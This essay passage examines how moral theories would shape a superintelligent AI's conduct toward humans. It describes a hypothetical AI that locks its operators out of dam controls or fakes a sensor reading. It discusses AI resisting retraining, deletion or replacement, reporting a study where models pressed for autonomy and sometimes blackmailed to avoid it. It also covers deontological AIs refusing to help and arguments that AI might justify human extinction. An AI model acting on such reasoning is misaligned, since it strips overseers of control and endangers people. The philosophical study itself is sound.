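Gewirth's principle gives full rights to anyone who acts for purposes, so it protects people even if the AI has nothing to gain from them. But infants do not yet act for purposes in Gewirth's sense, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities never will. Gewirth gave them rights in proportion to how closely they approach full agency. Harming a baby usually violates its parents' rights as well, but an orphan lacks this extra protection.

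A superintelligence might think that adult humans are to it what toddlers are to adults. Gewirth can answer that full rights depend only on having purposes, which helps adults but not infants. Beyleveld and Shaun Pattinson have proposed giving beings that might not be agents some benefit of the doubt, because nobody can be certain that another being is not an agent and wronging an agent is so serious. But an AI that could examine an infant's brain in detail might have very little doubt that the infant is not an agent.

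If the AI is itself an agent, it has the same rights as other agents, and retraining it against its will would seem to violate them. *Gewirth versus Kant on Kant’s Maxim of Reason* explains that Gewirth and Kant differ on whether an agent may give up this protection. Gewirth's principle lets an agent accept damage to her ability to act, unless other agents would suffer disproportionately against their will. Kant's formula of humanity forbids her to maim or destroy herself, even willingly, except to prevent equal or greater harm. So a Gewirthian AI that did not mind deletion could agree to it, but a Kantian AI that regarded itself as a rational being could not agree just to save its operators electricity. Developers might therefore prefer Gewirth's principle and train the AI not to mind deletion. A critic could object that willingness produced by training is not the informed, unforced choice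 that Gewirth called freedom.

Kant's formula protects rational beings, whether or not they are human. It covers a being, human or AI, only if that being is free in Kant's sense, which no experiment could establish. A superintelligence might predict people so well that it saw only natural causes at work in them. Kant wrote that we could still hold a man free even if we could calculate his conduct as exactly as an eclipse. An AI that accepted Kant's moral law but not this view of freedom might exclude humans from the law's protection.

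Gauthier's principle protects humans only while an AI gains from cooperating with them. An AI that needs people to run its power stations has a reason to treat them fairly, but it loses that reason once robots can do the work. An earlier promise to accept retraining might not protect humans either. If the operators had obtained it by threatening to delete the AI, the bargain would be coerced, and Gauthier did not expect people to keep coerced bargains reliably.

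Sidgwick's principle of benevolence covers infants, disabled people, animals and any AI that can be happy or suffer. This protection is the widest but also the least secure, because a large enough gain to others can outweigh anyone's interests.

| Principle | Whom it protects | When an AI may seriously harm humans | Shutdown or retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gewirth** | Agents fully, infants partly | To prevent worse damage to other agents | The AI may refuse, or agree if others do not suffer disproportionately |
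| **Kant** | Rational beings, perhaps including AIs | Never merely as a means to its ends | If it is a rational being, it may not accept destruction for mere convenience |
| **Gauthier** | Parties worth dealing with | When they have nothing to offer | It accepts if this is part of a fair bargain that still benefits it |
| **Sidgwick's benevolence** | Every being that can be happy or suffer | When this does the most good overall | It accepts if this does the most good overall |

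### What the AI at the dam would do

An AI that followed Gewirth would probably lock the operators out of the floodgate controls. He ranked rights by how much people need what those rights protect in order to act, so saving 2,000 lives takes priority over the operators' control of the floodgates for one night. Even if the AI did not mind being shut down, it could not accept a shutdown that would let the people in the valley drown.

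Sidgwick's principle also supports locking humans out if the expected benefits outweigh the harms, including the harm of making people distrust AI. Sidgwick thought it could be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do openly. An AI that followed him might therefore fake a sensor reading rather than announce that it was taking over.

A Kantian AI could not lie to its operators to save people in a valley from a flood. Kant held that lying is wrong even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. If the AI had promised to obey its operators, he would probably have required it to keep its word, since he treated helping others as a less strict duty. It could only warn the operators and argue with them, even if the valley then flooded. An AI that followed Gauthier might also obey, for a much worse reason. If it had bargained only with the operators, and the people in the valley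 had nothing to offer, it would have no moral reason to prevent their deaths.

Locking the operators out seems right here because the example stipulates that the AI is correct, but the operators cannot know that. Suppose an AI resists on 100 such occasions and is right on 95, saving 190,000 people. If its five mistakes kill more than 38,000 people each on average, it would have done better to obey every time. A mistaken dam controller is unlikely to kill that many, but a superintelligence might kill far more. Sidgwick's principle could therefore lead a very powerful AI to obey, though only if the AI judged its own reliability accurately.

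*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) proposes building AIs that are provably not conscious, so that they could not cite their own suffering or mistreatment as a reason to seek power. Such an AI would have no claims on its own behalf, but it would still have a reason to save the valley. According to the paper, a non-conscious AI might still resist shutdown for the greater good.

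### An experiment with virtuous and subordinate models

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, tested how a moral outlook affects a model's attitude to human control. They wrote three constitutions, or sets of principles for training. The "virtuous" one drew on Aristotle's ethics and combined honesty, justice and the pursuit of excellence with autonomy and self-worth. The "subordinate" one drew on his account of the natural slave, whose goals come from someone else. The "generic" one asked the model to be helpful and harmless. As in the experiment with consequentialist and Kantian principles, they trained separate versions of several models on answers rewritten to fit each constitution.

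One test measured whether the models would help with ordinary wrongdoing, such as harassment, cybercrime or making weapons. Another measured whether they endorsed 779 statements on topics such as gaining power and escaping human oversight. Before this training, the smallest model, Mistral-7B, gave unsafe answers to 96% of the harmful requests and risky answers to 64.7% of the statements.

All three constitutions tended to make models safer against ordinary misuse, and the virtuous models did as well as the generic ones. But the virtuous models endorsed significantly more of the risky statements than the others. The subordinate models endorsed the fewest, but were the most willing to help with wrongdoing. In a further experiment, the researchers gave a generic model more training. Virtuous examples made it endorse more risky statements and subordinate examples made it endorse fewer. More generic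 examples made no significant difference, so extra training alone does not explain the result.

A model may not act on what it endorses, so Del Pinal and colleagues also tested larger models in roles at imaginary organisations. In 50 conversations, someone with apparent authority pressed the model to give up things such as computing power or the ability to act without approval. In another 240 scenarios, the model read staff emails about a plan to replace or restrict it. Again, the virtuous versions resisted more than the subordinate ones and were safer against ordinary misuse.

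The title overstates these results. The virtuous constitution called for autonomy, so it is not very surprising that models trained on it valued independence. In the email scenarios, the score counted asking the organisation to reconsider as acting against its decision, along with much worse responses such as blackmail. The dam's operators would surely want their AI to ask them to reconsider. Del Pinal and colleagues say they measured dispositions that would make a superintelligence harder to control, not whether it would want to harm anyone. They think a virtuous superintelligence might let humans flourish, but that whether it did would not be entirely up to us.

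None of the constitutions came from Gewirth, Kant, Gauthier or Sidgwick. The experiment is still relevant to Gewirth and Kant, because both give rational agents a claim to direct their own lives, and an AI that thought it had the same claim might resist control in a similar way. The results for the subordinate models are just as important, because an AI that always obeyed would let the valley flood if its operators were mistaken and would flood it deliberately if they told it to.

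### Whether moral rules would make an AI safer

Sidgwick's AI is dangerous partly because it will do anything that leads to a good enough result. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that, under certain mathematical conditions, virtually any objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, because the agent can choose from a vast range of strategies, some of them extreme. Under those conditions, avoiding catastrophe requires limiting what the agent can do. The alternative is a "deontological" objective, which evaluates actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate people.

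This differs slightly from what moral philosophers mean by deontology. A system that imitates people will keep promises only as well as they do. The argument supports judging an AI by its actions, but it does not show that Kant's rules, or anyone else's, are the right ones.

D’Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that moral alignment and safe behaviour are less closely connected than many people have hoped, even when the morality in question is deontological. The difficulties depend on the rules:

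- **Causing harm is worse than failing to help.** Everyone who is born will suffer some harm, while nobody misses out by never existing. David Benatar has argued on similar grounds that people should stop having children. An AI that agreed might refuse to help with anything that leads to more births.
- **Do not put people at risk without their consent.** Opening the floodgates would ruin some farms, and the AI has no time to ask every farmer. If it applied this rule strictly, it could hardly do anything at all.
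- **Do not add up different people's losses.** John Taurek denied that we must save five people rather than one. An AI that took this to the limit might toss a coin between saving one person and saving everybody else.

In these cases, the AI mostly fails to help, and it does not attack anyone. Even an AI that considered births regrettable would break its own rule by forcibly sterilising people. Someone who mainly fears that an AI will seize control would find one that does too little much less frightening than one that does too much.

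Many deontologists allow exceptions when enough is at stake. They might say that it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save five people, but permissible to do so to save a million. Humans rarely face such choices, whereas a superintelligence might face them often, or think that it did. Rules without exceptions would be safer in this respect, but they can have terrible results. D'Alessandro concludes that where safety and moral alignment conflict, we should prefer safety.

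### Hendrycks on replacing humans with happier AIs

Sidgwick thought a population should ideally grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible. Suppose eight billion humans have ten units of happiness each, for a total of 80 billion. If the same resources could support a trillion AIs with one unit each, the total would be a trillion. By Sidgwick's standard, replacing the humans with AIs would seem to be an improvement, even though each AI would be less happy than each human had been.

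Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that this kind of thinking is a real danger. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being, and do not care which species has it.
2. AIs might become capable of much more pleasure than humans for the same energy, and there could be far more of them.
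3. The sum would then be greatest if AIs received nearly everything.
4. Many influential people at AI companies are total utilitarians or lean that way.
5. So if they had to choose between protecting humanity and allowing an enormous amount of AI happiness, some of them might risk human extinction.

Hendrycks cites a paper in which Bostrom and Carl Shulman discuss a compromise that gives such AIs 99.99% of resources and humans the other 0.01%. He thinks this reveals Bostrom and Shulman's priorities. The deal need not be bad for humans, since 0.01% of a galaxy with 100 billion stars is ten million stars. But Hendrycks's main concern is that nobody could control events precisely enough to guarantee humans their share.

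The first three steps plausibly describe what total utilitarianism implies, if AIs can have well-being. The evidence for the last two is weaker. Hendrycks names people at Anthropic with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, but some of these ties are marriages or a shared house, and he accepts that possibly none of these people favour human extinction. He also quotes the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, but this is one person's estimate rather than a survey result.

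In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, some participants reply that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control, because AIs might have no well-being, might have more suffering than happiness, or might fail to build a flourishing future. One adds that an AI with the wrong goals would not maximise anybody's well-being. These are good reasons for caution now, but they depend on claims about AIs that could turn out to be false. Another participant complains that Hendrycks rejects impartiality simply because he dislikes its conclusions, and points out that slave owners would have disliked them too.

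Hendrycks wants AIs to follow common-sense morality, and proposes a theory called Eigenism, on which we should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are to us. He criticises Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian, for wanting to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Adelstein had already attacked Eigenism in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*. He objects that it gives us more reason to help someone who shares our favourite colour, and that, by Hendrycks's own illustrative figures, each person should give himself about 360 billion times as much weight as a foreign stranger.

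Eigenism also seems risky to give to an AI. Under it, each agent should favour those who resemble that agent, and an AI may resemble other AIs much more than it resembles humans. Training on human writing might make an AI somewhat like us, but human survival would then depend on how close that resemblance was.

The problem also arises outside utilitarianism. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), Eric Schwitzgebel describes a draft paper in which he and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong review three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI. They argue that all three books accept general principles that could put human interests far below those of other beings, but play down this implication. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* suggests that an AI that believed it was conscious might conclude that killing all humans was right. It calls this "an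 actual alignment success", since the AI would be doing what it had concluded was moral.

### If a correct morality demanded human extinction

Dung writes in a footnote that a morally adequate superintelligence might cause human extinction if extinction were morally good, but that "in this case we probably ought not to resist it". If "ought" means "morally ought", this is hard to deny, provided that extinction would be better than any alternative and not merely good. It would be odd to say that morality requires something but permits us to prevent it.

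A true morality might never demand human extinction. If Gewirth is right, killing everyone would violate the rights of every agent on Earth, and no amount of happiness for AIs that do not yet exist could justify it. Kant's formula of humanity also forbids using people merely as a means to a better world. But neither principle clearly rules out a gentler kind of extinction, in which an AI honestly persuades everyone to stop having children, because people who never exist have no rights to violate.

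*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* distinguishes three views about what would be bad about it. On the first, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad, for example because people die in terror. On the second, it is also bad because everything valuable that humanity might have achieved is lost. On the third, it would be better if humanity no longer existed. If AIs would achieve as much in our place, someone who holds the second view need object only to the harm done along the way. Someone who holds the first view would condemn a massacre unless the value of the AIs' future could outweigh the harm.

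Even people who think that morality could demand human extinction should be slow to believe an AI that says it does. Suppose they see one chance in a thousand that morality demands this, and a 10% chance that the AI's moral reasoning is faulty. Suppose also that a sound AI would announce the demand if and only if it were real, while a faulty one would announce it 5% of the time either way. After an announcement, the chance that the demand was real would still be only about 15%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the announcement would be better evidence that the AI was faulty than that morality demanded extinction. Extinction is also permanent, so people would have good reason to resist at least until they could check the claim.

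Others think that human survival should not depend on the answer. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* describes a view called human species preservationism, on which the survival of the human species matters most. Williams defended a less sweeping loyalty to humanity in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined benevolent and much wiser aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. Williams thought that if some humans sided with the aliens because the aliens' moral argument seemed sound, other humans could fairly ask them which side they were on.

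People who refuse to die so that happier beings can replace them are not wronging anyone in the way slave owners did, unless the AIs already exist and need what humans have. The natural objection is that slave owners also put their own side first, but they could have freed their slaves and gone on living, and they were defending a wrong they were doing to others.

Dung may be right that it would be wrong for humans to resist, but resisting might still not be irrational. On Parfit's view, people's partial reasons to protect themselves and their children could be sufficient reasons to resist.
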